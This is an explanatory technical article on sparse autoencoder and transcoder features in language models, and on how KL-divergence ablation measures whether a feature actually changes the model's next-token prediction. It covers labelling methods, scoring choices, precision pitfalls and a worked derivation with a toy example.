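# Feature activation and causal effect: using KL-divergence ablation to tell which sparse features change a model's output

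## What a sparse feature reads and what it writes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It splits that activity into thousands of components, nearly all of which are zero on any given piece of text. Each component is called a sparse feature, or a "latent" in some papers. Researchers became interested in these features because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons. Sparse features tend to be narrower. For example, one may respond to Polish surnames and another to a particular word. This narrowness makes them a more convenient unit for describing what happens inside a model.

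Anyone who relies on a feature as evidence needs to know which inputs make it fire and how its firing changes the model's output. Most published descriptions cover only the inputs. The KL-ablation score measures the effect on the output. To compute it, a researcher removes the feature, runs the rest of the model and measures how far the prediction moves.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

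Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each position separately.

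The residual stream, a running vector at each token position, connects these layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the standard account. The model turns each token into a vector. The attention sublayer computes an output from the vectors at this and earlier positions and adds it to the vector at this position. The MLP sublayer then adds its own output, and the next layer starts from the sum. Because each sublayer only adds to the stream, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and all earlier sublayer outputs at that position. Researchers therefore describe sublayers as reading from the stream and writing to it.

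After the last layer, the model converts this vector into scores. As an explainer by the Bau Lab sets out, it passes the final vector at the last token through a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

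Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution, and a feature affects the model's prediction at a position only if it changes that distribution.

### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder attaches to one place in the model, often the residual stream at a chosen layer. Its encoder takes the vector $x$ found there and computes a much longer vector $z$:

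$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, a number for how strongly the feature fires on that token. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed decoder direction $d_i$, and $b$ is a constant bias. The feature's write is $z_i d_i$, the vector it contributes at that token. The reconstruction is never exact. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) keep the remainder as an explicit error term, so that $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$. In their autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small research model, the error accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in $x$.

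In a sparse autoencoder, only a small fraction of the features fire on any given token. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 46,080 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. In one ordinary autoencoder at layer 6, about 26,000 features remained in use after training, and on average about 69 of them fired on each token.

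A transcoder has the same two parts, but it takes an MLP sublayer's input and learns to predict that sublayer's output (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Its features approximate a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe a state the model has already reached.

In both tools, the encoder determines when a feature fires and how strongly, and the decoder determines what the feature adds. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat it as a pair of encoder and decoder vectors, arguing that reading and writing are distinct operations and either can be interpretable without the other. The two vectors are often similar, and Liu and Deng report high alignment between them in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Even perfect alignment would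 not determine how later layers process what the feature writes.

Training does not settle that matter either. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, state the basic objective, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Neither term includes the model's output, so training rewards an autoencoder for capturing any regular variation in $x$, whether or not later layers respond to it. Karvonen and colleagues call these goals proxies, used because no one has a list of a model's true features to train against. Across more than 200 autoencoders, they found that gains on the proxies did not reliably carry over to more practical tests.

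Braun and colleagues tested the effect of training autoencoders on reconstruction by training others to match the model's output distribution instead. Inserting the ordinary layer-6 autoencoder into GPT-2 small raised the model's prediction loss by 0.145, with 69 features active per token. An output-trained autoencoder raised it by 0.144 with only 28. However, the output-trained version could reach the right prediction by a different route through the later layers, and the activations there did diverge from the original model's, so the comparison is imperfect. A third version, trained with an added penalty for this divergence, raised the loss slightly less and used 37 features, still little more than half the ordinary number. This suggests that much of what reconstruction training captures has little effect on the prediction.

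### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To name a feature, a researcher usually runs a large body of text through the model, records the feature's activation on every token and collects the passages with the highest values. A person or a second language model looks for what the passages have in common and writes a short description. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) traces the automated method, in which a language model writes the description, to 2023, when Bills and colleagues applied it to neurons and Bricken and colleagues extended it to sparse autoencoders. Newer variants use agents that propose an explanation, test it against activations and revise it.

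The procedure is popular partly because it is cheap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 received 40 top-activating examples for each feature, with 32 tokens of surrounding context, and wrote an explanation. Labelling 540 features cost about $5, and checking the labels cost another $45.

The checks concern the input side as well. In that pipeline, a language model read the explanation and judged which of 100 further examples would activate the feature; half of them did. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another common check, in which a model predicts the activation on each token from the description alone and the predictions are then correlated with the true values. A label can score perfectly on either check without any test of the feature's effect on the output. Some users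 of these labels acknowledge this limit. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats its labels as brief aids to interpretation, not as definitive names for parts of the model.

A label based on the text that activates a feature can omit how the feature changes the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature labelled "References to political events and milestones" from its top-activating text. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding, which shows the tokens it favours, gave words for days, weeks, weekends and months. Forcing its activation to a high value on random prompts, and noting which logits changed most, also gave time periods, along with some programming terms. The label accurately describes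 where the feature fires, but a reader who had only the label would expect it to promote political vocabulary, and it mostly promotes words for time.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 features: a label based on the text that activates the feature, and a description based on its decoder direction. The two were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they described different but compatible aspects of the feature. One such feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the word "war", apparently to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For another 23 percent, the decoder description was a broader version of the label, and for 13 percent the two had no clear relation. The sample included only features whose descriptions had passed tests on both the input and output sides, so these shares may not hold for features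 in general.

Labels carry some information about a feature's effects. In a separate test, a language model chose which of three sets of generated text came from amplifying the labelled feature. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly about 49 percent of the time using labels based on the text that most activated the feature, against 33 percent by chance. Using descriptions based on the feature's decoder direction raised this to about 57 percent.

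Amplification is also an imperfect test of what a feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines a layer-8 feature in a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". Its decoder direction also aligns with variants of "primary", so what the feature reads and what it writes appear to match. Yet amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt hardly made those variants more likely. The feature's output score, which is close to 1 when amplification makes one of the aligned tokens nearly certain, was 0.000005. At very high amplification the model repeated the word "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". The feature can evidently affect the output, but not in a way one would predict from its label or its aligned tokens. The experiment also pushed the feature well beyond its ordinary range, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on the feature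 in normal text. Removing the feature tests that more directly.

### Removing a feature and measuring the change

Ablation means taking away a feature's write and running the rest of the model as usual. In the simplest version the researcher sets $z_i$ to zero. Liu and Deng note that this amounts to one subtraction from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - z_i\, d_i$$

Setting a feature's activation to zero subtracts what the feature writes from the activation vector. All other features, the bias and the reconstruction error stay the same, so any later change in the model comes from that subtraction. For a transcoder, the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the output of the MLP sublayer. Some experiments instead replace the activation with the feature's average, or with its value on another text, to keep the altered vector closer to those that normally occur in the model.

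The model now has two next-token distributions for the same text: $p$ from the ordinary run and $q$ from the run without the feature. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart they are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\, \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is a sum over the vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its original probability to its probability after ablation, weighted by the original probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

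Suppose that after the word "primary" a model gives "school" a probability of 0.7, "care" 0.2 and "colour" 0.1, and that ablating a feature changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.085 nats. Swapping the original and ablated distributions gives about 0.092, so the direction should be reported with the value. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) follows the convention above. Its feature experiment sets the activation to zero before decoding and computes the divergence of the ablated distribution from the original over the full vocabulary.

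Other measures track particular tokens. Marks and colleagues, for instance, measured the difference in log probability between verb forms such as "is" and "are". This works well when a researcher already has a specific behaviour in mind. KL divergence measures change anywhere in the distribution, so it is more useful when researchers don't know in advance which tokens a feature affects. To compute a full KL-ablation score, they also have to choose which tokens to test and how to summarise the results.

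Braun and colleagues examined the direction along which activity at layer 10 of GPT-2 small varies most, largely because of extreme values at the first token of a text. At every later position, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from a different text. This changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance. Yet the ordinary autoencoder reproduced the component faithfully. A cluster of features pointing away from that direction contained 593 features from the ordinary autoencoder and 2 from the autoencoder with output-based training and the added penalty. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can faithfully encode variation that the model's prediction hardly depends on. It doesn't establish that any of the 593 features has no effect, because it altered a whole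 direction and did not ablate the features one at a time.

The encoder alone determines a feature's activation, and labeling the feature by its highest activations doesn't measure its effect on the model's output. Strong activation by itself therefore doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

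## How a KL-ablation score is computed

The calculation behind the score comes from earlier work on single dimensions of a model's internal vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors that researchers use to judge how similarly a model represents two words. They found that a few dimensions dominated it. In GPT-2's final layer, 3 of the 768 dimensions accounted for about 97 percent of the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, another language model, a single dimension accounted for 99 percent or more.

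Timkey and van Schijndel wanted to know whether the models' predictions also depended on these few dimensions. They fixed one dimension at zero, ran the model and measured how far its output distribution moved. They defined the importance of dimension $i$ in layer $\ell$ of model $f$ as the mean of that movement over $n$ inputs:

$$I(i,\ell,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_f(s)\,\|\,P_f(s \mid f_\ell^i(s)=0)\big]$$

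Here $P_f(s)$ is the ordinary output distribution for input $s$, and the other is the distribution with the dimension fixed at zero. They computed this for the last four layers of GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa, using 10,000 output distributions per model on text from English Wikipedia. They preferred KL divergence to accuracy or perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts real text) because they wanted to measure how much the predictions changed, not how well the model performed on a task.

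In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's share of cosine similarity and its effect on the output was milder in BERT. Ablating a dominant dimension often changed the output more than ablating an ordinary one, but a dimension's share of the similarity measure did not determine how much it influenced the output.

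The 2021 experiment averaged over all inputs, which was a natural choice because a dimension has some value on every token. A sparse feature is zero on most tokens, and its autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so adapting the formula to sparse features requires several decisions that the 2021 experiment did not.

### From one forward pass to a score

To score feature $i$ on a body of text, a researcher takes these steps:

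1. Run the unmodified model and store its next-token distribution $p_t$ at each position $t$.
2. Pass the vector $x_t$ at the autoencoder's layer through the encoder, which gives the activation $z_{t,i}$.
3. Set that activation to zero, decode, and add back the reconstruction error.
4. Put the result into the model in place of $x_t$ and run the remaining layers, which gives a new distribution $q_t$.
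5. Compute $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$ over the whole vocabulary.
6. Average the result over a chosen set of tokens $T$.

Because the error goes back in, step 3 amounts to subtracting the feature's write, $z_{t,i}\,d_i$, from $x_t$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this for whole sets of features: it subtracts the sum of their writes from the residual stream and lets the forward pass continue. The score is then

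$$S_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

The fourth step takes the most computation because each feature needs its own run through the later layers. A faster estimate from gradients doesn't work here, since the first-order estimate of the KL is zero whatever the true effect. Researchers therefore tend to score only some of the features. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, scored the 100 features that a gradient method had ranked as most important to a task. The feature experiment in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* began with 71 features, of which 57 fired in the evaluation texts. These gave 303 feature-context pairs, each with its own ablation.

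A feature that doesn't fire anywhere in the text can be used to check the procedure. Subtracting it removes nothing, so its score must be exactly zero. Any other value indicates a mistake in the code or rounding error.

### Choices that change the number

The KL-ablation score has no standard definition, so two researchers who follow the steps above, or similar ones, can report very different numbers for the same feature.

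Most papers that give the KL-divergence formula put the original distribution first, as Timkey and van Schijndel did. Reversing the order makes little difference when the ablation changes little, but it can matter a lot when the change is large. Suppose an ablation raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The divergence is about 0.69 nats with the original distribution first and about 2.76 with the ablated distribution first. If the ablation lowers the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the values swap. The usual order therefore gives a higher score when an ablation makes a likely token very unlikely than when it does the reverse.

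**Baseline.** Some experiments leave out the reconstruction error in step 3 and put the decoder's output directly into the model, which is called splicing. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this at each layer where they ablated groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. Splicing changes the output even without any ablation. Comparing the untouched model with a spliced model that lacks the feature therefore gives a KL that includes the effect of the imperfect reconstruction as well as the effect of the feature.

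That damage can be far larger than the effect of ablating a feature. Inserting Braun and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.145. In Elimadi's experiments on versions of the same model, the median ablation KL of a feature was about 0.001. The two figures come from different autoencoders and different measures, but the first is more than a hundred times the second, so these differences are unlikely to change the conclusion.

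Results from Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, may show this problem. They tested whether features that survive pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, matter more to the output. They encoded the residual stream, set one feature to zero, decoded, and put the result back into the model. They describe no step that restores the error. In unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the 100 features that best survived pruning had a mean KL of 0.695, and the 100 that survived worst had a mean of 0.696. Across six comparisons, the two groups never differed by more than 1.2 percent. They concluded that surviving pruning does not predict a feature's causal importance.

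Reconstruction error is another possible explanation. The Gemma 3 autoencoder had 9,216 features, of which 64 fired on each token, and the experiment measured the output at the last token of 64 prompts. An average feature would fire at that position in fewer than one of the 64 prompts. Even with effects from earlier positions, single features seem unlikely to produce a mean KL near 0.7 in both groups. The mean KL was also higher when the reconstruction was worse. Among the three unpruned models, it was lowest for Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder left the least variance unexplained (36 percent), and highest for Gemma 2 2B, whose autoencoder left the most (41 percent). Pruning lowered both the mean KL and the unexplained variance in the two Gemma models and raised both in Llama. If this explanation is right, the experiment mostly measured the autoencoders' reconstruction error, and we still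 don't know whether the surviving features matter more.

There are two common remedies besides restoring the error. One is to splice the autoencoder into both runs, so that $p$ and $q$ contain the same reconstruction damage. The score then describes a slightly altered model. The other is to measure the damage separately and subtract it. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does this in a quantity it calls causal importance, averaged over layers. For a single layer it is

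$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{orig}} \,\|\, \tilde{p}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{orig}} \,\|\, p_{\text{sparse}})$$

where $p_{\text{sparse}}$ is the output with the reconstruction in place and $\tilde{p}$ is the output after the ablation as well. KL divergences don't add up neatly, however. If the reconstruction happens to make a token too likely and the ablation makes it less likely again, the two changes partly cancel. The result can then be negative for a feature that the model does use.

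Some researchers replace an activation with its average instead of zero, to keep the model nearer its normal states. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, reports the KL under both replacements for attention heads, which produce some output on every token. The same two heads in layer 22 had the largest KL values either way.

The case for the average is weaker with sparse features, because zero is already their most common value. Replacing a feature's activation with its average also changes tokens on which the feature did not fire. If a feature fires with an activation of 2 on half of all tokens, its average is 1, so the replacement adds the feature at strength 1 to the other half. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested both methods. Many features never fired at the final position, so zeroing them changed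 nothing there. Replacing a feature's activation with its average shifted the score measured at that position whenever the feature did not fire there.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses a more drastic removal, called projection ablation. For a decoder direction $d$ of length 1, it subtracts everything the residual stream contains along that direction:

$$x' = x - \langle x, d\rangle\, d$$

Suppose a feature writes 3 units along $d$, and other features and the error contribute 2 more. Ablating the feature removes 3 units, but projecting out $d$ removes all 5. Projection also changes activations at tokens where the feature does not fire. The resulting KL measures the importance of the direction, which usually differs from the importance of the feature.

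**Which tokens to average over.** This choice can reverse a ranking. Take two features and suppose that each affects only the predictions at tokens where it fires:

| | Fires on | KL when it fires | Mean over all tokens | Mean over firing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Feature B | 1 token in 2 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

B scores twice as high as A when the score is averaged over all tokens, but A scores 250 times as high as B when each feature's score is averaged over only the tokens on which it fires. The mean over all tokens equals the firing rate multiplied by the mean over firing tokens, so if a paper reports the firing rate and either mean, readers can calculate the other. The mean over all tokens better measures how much the model's predictions on ordinary text depend on a feature. Most readers of a feature's label want to know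 what happens when the feature fires, and the mean over firing tokens is better for that.

Measuring a rare feature also takes much more text. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about ten on which A fires. With only the final tokens of 64 prompts, there would be roughly a 6 percent chance that A fires at least once. Some studies set a minimum for this reason. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which works with an image encoder, tests a feature only if it is active on at least 8 selection images and at least 8 scoring images. Elimadi instead excluded features that never fired on the test prompts and reported their number separately.

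A researcher can summarize a feature's KL values across tokens by their mean, median or maximum. A mean of 0.5 over ten firing tokens could come from ten similar effects, or from nine zeros and a single value of 5. The maximum would reveal that one large effect, but it tends to grow as the researcher adds text, and one odd token can determine it. The median can miss effects that occur on only a few tokens. Over all tokens, it is zero for any feature that fires on fewer than half of them and affects only those predictions.

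The same skew appears across features. In Elimadi's ordinary GPT-2 model, the mean KL across 100 features was between 0.005 and 0.011, depending on which of three random seeds was used to train the autoencoder. The median was about 0.001, and a tenth of the features had values above roughly 0.02. Elimadi compared this model with one trained to withstand small disturbances of its input. The medians were close, but the robust model had a lower mean for two of the seeds and a higher mean for the third. When a few features account for most of the total, a difference between two means may reflect only those features.

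Attention carries information forward, so a feature that fires on one token can change the prediction many tokens later. The feature may therefore need to be ablated at an earlier position than the one where the effect is measured. Elimadi tested features on indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An early version of the test ablated features only at the last position, where the model gives its answer, but 98 of the 100 features never fired there. They fired mostly on the names. Elimadi then changed the test to ablate each feature wherever it fired among the names and the last position, and all 100 were active.

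If a feature is ablated throughout a text, averaging the KL only over the tokens where it fires misses such delayed effects. Averaging over every later position includes them, but also includes many values near zero. When the model generates the text itself, the two runs continue different texts after the first word on which they differ. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, avoided this by feeding both versions of the model the text that the unablated one had written. They then averaged the KL over all the generated tokens. Their ablations removed attention heads and experts (sublayers that a model uses selectively), but the same method works for features.

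Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so rounding can erase small effects. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 64 and 128 are half a unit apart, so subtracting 0.2 from a residual-stream entry of 100 gives 100 again. Another 16-bit format, float16, has finer steps but can't represent numbers above 65,504. Borobia and colleagues lost two runs to this limit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to switch an experiment from float16 to bfloat16 after an ablation of 50 features in a Qwen model overflowed.

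The 32-bit format avoids most of these problems but uses more memory and compute. In any format, a researcher can estimate the noise by running the unmodified model twice, with the texts batched differently, and computing the KL between the two outputs. A feature whose score is no higher than this value has no measurable effect in that set-up. This check matters most for features like B, which have only a small effect on each token.

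The table sets out how several of these papers made their choices.

| Source | What it removes | Where it measures the output | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timkey and van Schijndel | One dimension, set to zero | 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text | Mean over all predictions |
| Elimadi | One feature, set to zero at selected positions | Predictions on task prompts | Mean, median and 90th percentile across features that fire |
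| Borobia and colleagues | One feature, set to zero before decoding | Last token of 64 prompts | Mean for each group of features |
| Deng and colleagues | A group of features, with autoencoders spliced in | Next token after a prompt | Total for each group |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | Everything along a decoder direction | Individual held-out tokens | Correlation with other scores, token by token |
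| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention heads or experts | Every token of a generated reply | Mean over the reply |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, and their names can be misleading. For example, *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "KL Div. Score" for a whole autoencoder, for which a higher number means the output changed less.

### KL divergence beside loss, logit difference and accuracy

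KL divergence is one of several ways to compare the two runs, and the most similar alternative is the change in loss. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word $y$ that actually came next, so ablation changes the loss by $\ln p(y) - \ln q(y)$.

In the earlier "primary" example, ablation changed the probabilities of "school", "care" and "colour" from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss rises by 0.336 if the next word is "school", but falls by 0.405 if it is "care" and by 0.693 if it is "colour". Averaging these changes, weighted by the original probabilities, gives the KL divergence, 0.085. KL is therefore the average change in loss that would result if each next word occurred as often as the original model predicts.

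Real text may not match the model's predictions. Suppose the three words follow "primary" 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. In that case, the feature was making the model overconfident, and removing it lowers the average loss by 0.092, while the KL is still 0.085. With frequencies between these two cases, the average change in loss can be zero even though every prediction changed. KL can't cancel in this way because it is never negative. However, only the change in loss shows whether a feature helps or harms prediction.

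Negative values occur in practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scores features by how much removing them changes the loss. For the 50 most important features in Pythia-160M, the changes in loss from removing each feature's whole write summed to 3.376 nats per prediction. Removing only the part of each write along the main direction of variation in the model's activity gave a sum of −0.027.

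Loss can also fail to separate cases that KL can distinguish. Jin and colleagues compared several kinds of autoencoder by splicing each into Gemma 2 2B. All but one kind fully preserved the model's loss, and a reconstruction can even score better than the original on their loss measure. They also used KL to measure how far the output had moved from the original model's.

Logit difference is more selective. It is the logit of one chosen token minus the logit of another, usually a right answer and a plausible wrong one. In the "primary" example, the difference between "school" and "care" falls from 1.25 to 0.51. Logit difference has a sign and measures exactly the behaviour under study, but it ignores every other token. If an ablation halved the probabilities of both "school" and "care" and gave the rest to "colour", their logit difference would stay at 1.25, while the KL would be about 0.45.

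A feature may also change the model's choice of punctuation or style, which raises the KL without changing the answer to the task. For this reason, Elimadi used KL together with task-specific measures. Elimadi ranked features by logit difference on the name task. On a second task, in which the model completes a range of years, Elimadi ranked them by the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. Elimadi then ablated the same features and computed the KL to test whether they also affected the rest of the output.

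Accuracy is the coarsest of these measures. On the name task, Elimadi counted a prompt as correct if the right name had the higher logit. Ablating a feature could cut the logit difference from 3 to 1 on every prompt without changing the accuracy. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it requires a task with a correct answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used KL for open-ended prompts, which have no correct answer, and separately measured accuracy on mathematics problems while adding random noise to parts of the model. The heads that changed the output most when ablated were also the ones where noise lowered accuracy most.

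A KL value measures how much a model's output changes, but not which words become more or less likely. When Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of China, it gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. After they ablated a group of features associated with China, the most likely answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. After they ablated a group associated with capital cities, the most likely words were "the" and "China", and "Beijing" fell to 6 percent. These probabilities imply a KL of roughly 2.5 nats or more in both cases. Only the predicted words show that the first ablation removed the country and the second removed the "capital of" relation.

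## Why a strongly firing feature can leave the prediction unchanged

Ablating a feature subtracts its write, $z\,d$ (subscripts dropped), from the residual stream. The activation $z$ affects only the length of this vector. How far the prediction moves also depends on the vector's direction, because the later layers and the unembedding respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. For small writes, one formula combines these influences and gives the condition under which a feature can fire strongly without changing the prediction.

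### From the write to the KL divergence

The later layers turn the change in the residual stream into a change in the final vector, which the unembedding multiplies. For a small change, the relation is close to linear:

$$\Delta h \approx -z\,J d$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final vector changes with entry $j$ of the residual stream at the feature's layer.

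The unembedding has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$, so that token's logit changes by $s_v = w_v \cdot \Delta h$. The softmax then multiplies each original probability $p(v)$ by $e^{s_v}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Putting these new probabilities into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \sum_v p(v)\,e^{s_v} \;-\; \sum_v p(v)\,s_v$$

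When the logit changes are small, the first term is approximately their mean plus half their variance, both weighted by $p$. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(s)$$

Removing a feature therefore changes the prediction only if it moves some logits more than others. In terms of the feature's write, the same result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,z^2\,d^\top G\,d, \qquad G = J^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(w)\,J$$

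The middle factor of $G$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with each row weighted by its token's probability. It is large along directions in which the rows of the plausible tokens differ. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the same approximation.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derived this formula in *FishBack* for activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Dario Picozzi tested it in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* by making small changes to the activations of 11 models from six families and comparing the measured KL with the prediction. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with a median of 1.000.

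### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has nothing after the feature's layer except the unembedding. Its residual stream has four entries, it has no normalisation, and its vocabulary has three words with these unembedding rows:

- "cat": (1, 0, 0, 1)
- "dog": (0, 1, 0, 1)
- "fish": (0, 0, 0, 1)

On some input, the residual stream is (1, 0, 40, 5). The logits are then 6, 5 and 5, and the probabilities are 0.576 for "cat" and 0.212 for each of the others. Three features produce this vector. Their decoder directions are unit vectors along the first, third and fourth coordinates, and their activations are 1, 40 and 5, respectively. The table gives the effect of ablating each feature.

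| Write removed | Change in the three logits | Measured KL | KL from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 on coordinate 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 on coordinate 4 | −5, −5, −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on coordinate 1 | −1, 0, 0 | 0.123 | 0.122 |

The most active feature has no effect on the logits, however large its activation, because every unembedding row has a zero in the third position. The feature on coordinate 4 raises all three logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Only the weakest feature affects the probabilities. Removing it lowers the logit of "cat" to 5, and all three words then have a probability of one third.

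The formula gives 0.122 for this last feature. There are no later layers, so $J$ leaves vectors unchanged and $G$ is the covariance of the rows. The first entry is 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other words, so its variance is 0.576 × 0.424, or 0.244, and the formula takes half of that.

A strong feature's direction must be almost exactly perpendicular to coordinate 1 to have no effect. Suppose the feature writes 40 units in a direction whose cosine with coordinate 1 is 0.025, which is within a degree and a half of perpendicular. Ablation again removes 40 × 0.025 = 1 unit from coordinate 1, and the KL is again about 0.123. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative, so a feature that writes 40 units in a random direction would usually have some effect on the prediction.

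The example also shows why a sparse autoencoder would learn the feature on coordinate 3. Leaving its write out of the reconstruction adds 40², or 1,600, to the squared error, while leaving out the write on coordinate 1 adds only 1. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out this mismatch between ordinary squared distance and distance under $G$, which measures the change in the model's predictions. Two activation vectors can be far apart in squared distance but very close under $G$.

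### How the factors behave in a trained model

In the formula, KL is proportional to the square of the activation, so doubling a feature's activation on a token would quadruple its KL if everything else stayed the same. Stronger firing should therefore go with a larger effect for a single feature in similar contexts. When comparing different features, the size of the effect also depends on $d^\top G\,d$, which can differ between them by any factor.

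The size of the vector a feature contributes depends on the length of its decoder direction as well as on its activation. Doubling that length and halving the activation leaves the vector unchanged, so activations from different features are comparable only when their decoder directions have the same length. Many training methods fix this length at 1. When a method doesn't, the length of the contributed vector is a better measure of a feature's size than its activation.

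The formula also gives the effect of removing several features at once if $z\,d$ is replaced by the sum of their writes. Because the formula squares that sum, the KL from removing features together generally differs from the total of their individual KL values. Removing two features that each lower the logit of "cat" by the same small amount produces about four times the KL of removing one. If one feature raises the logit and the other lowers it by the same amount, their effects cancel.

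The Jacobian accounts for the later layers. The vector a feature adds to the residual stream passes through to the end, along with anything later sublayers compute from it. Those sublayers can amplify the vector, subtract it or turn it into a different one. A feature whose own direction has no effect on the logits can therefore still affect the prediction if a later layer responds to it. To study a feature's effect at a later position, a researcher uses the Jacobian from the feature's position to the final vector at that later position.

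The covariance depends on the prediction. A token with almost no probability contributes almost nothing to it, even if its logit changes a lot, and when one token is nearly certain, the whole covariance is small. Suppose coordinate 1 in the toy model were 10 instead of 1, and the feature still contributed one unit of it. The probability of "cat" would be above 0.9999. The feature's activation and direction would be unchanged, but ablating it would give a KL of about 0.000065, less than a thousandth of its earlier effect.

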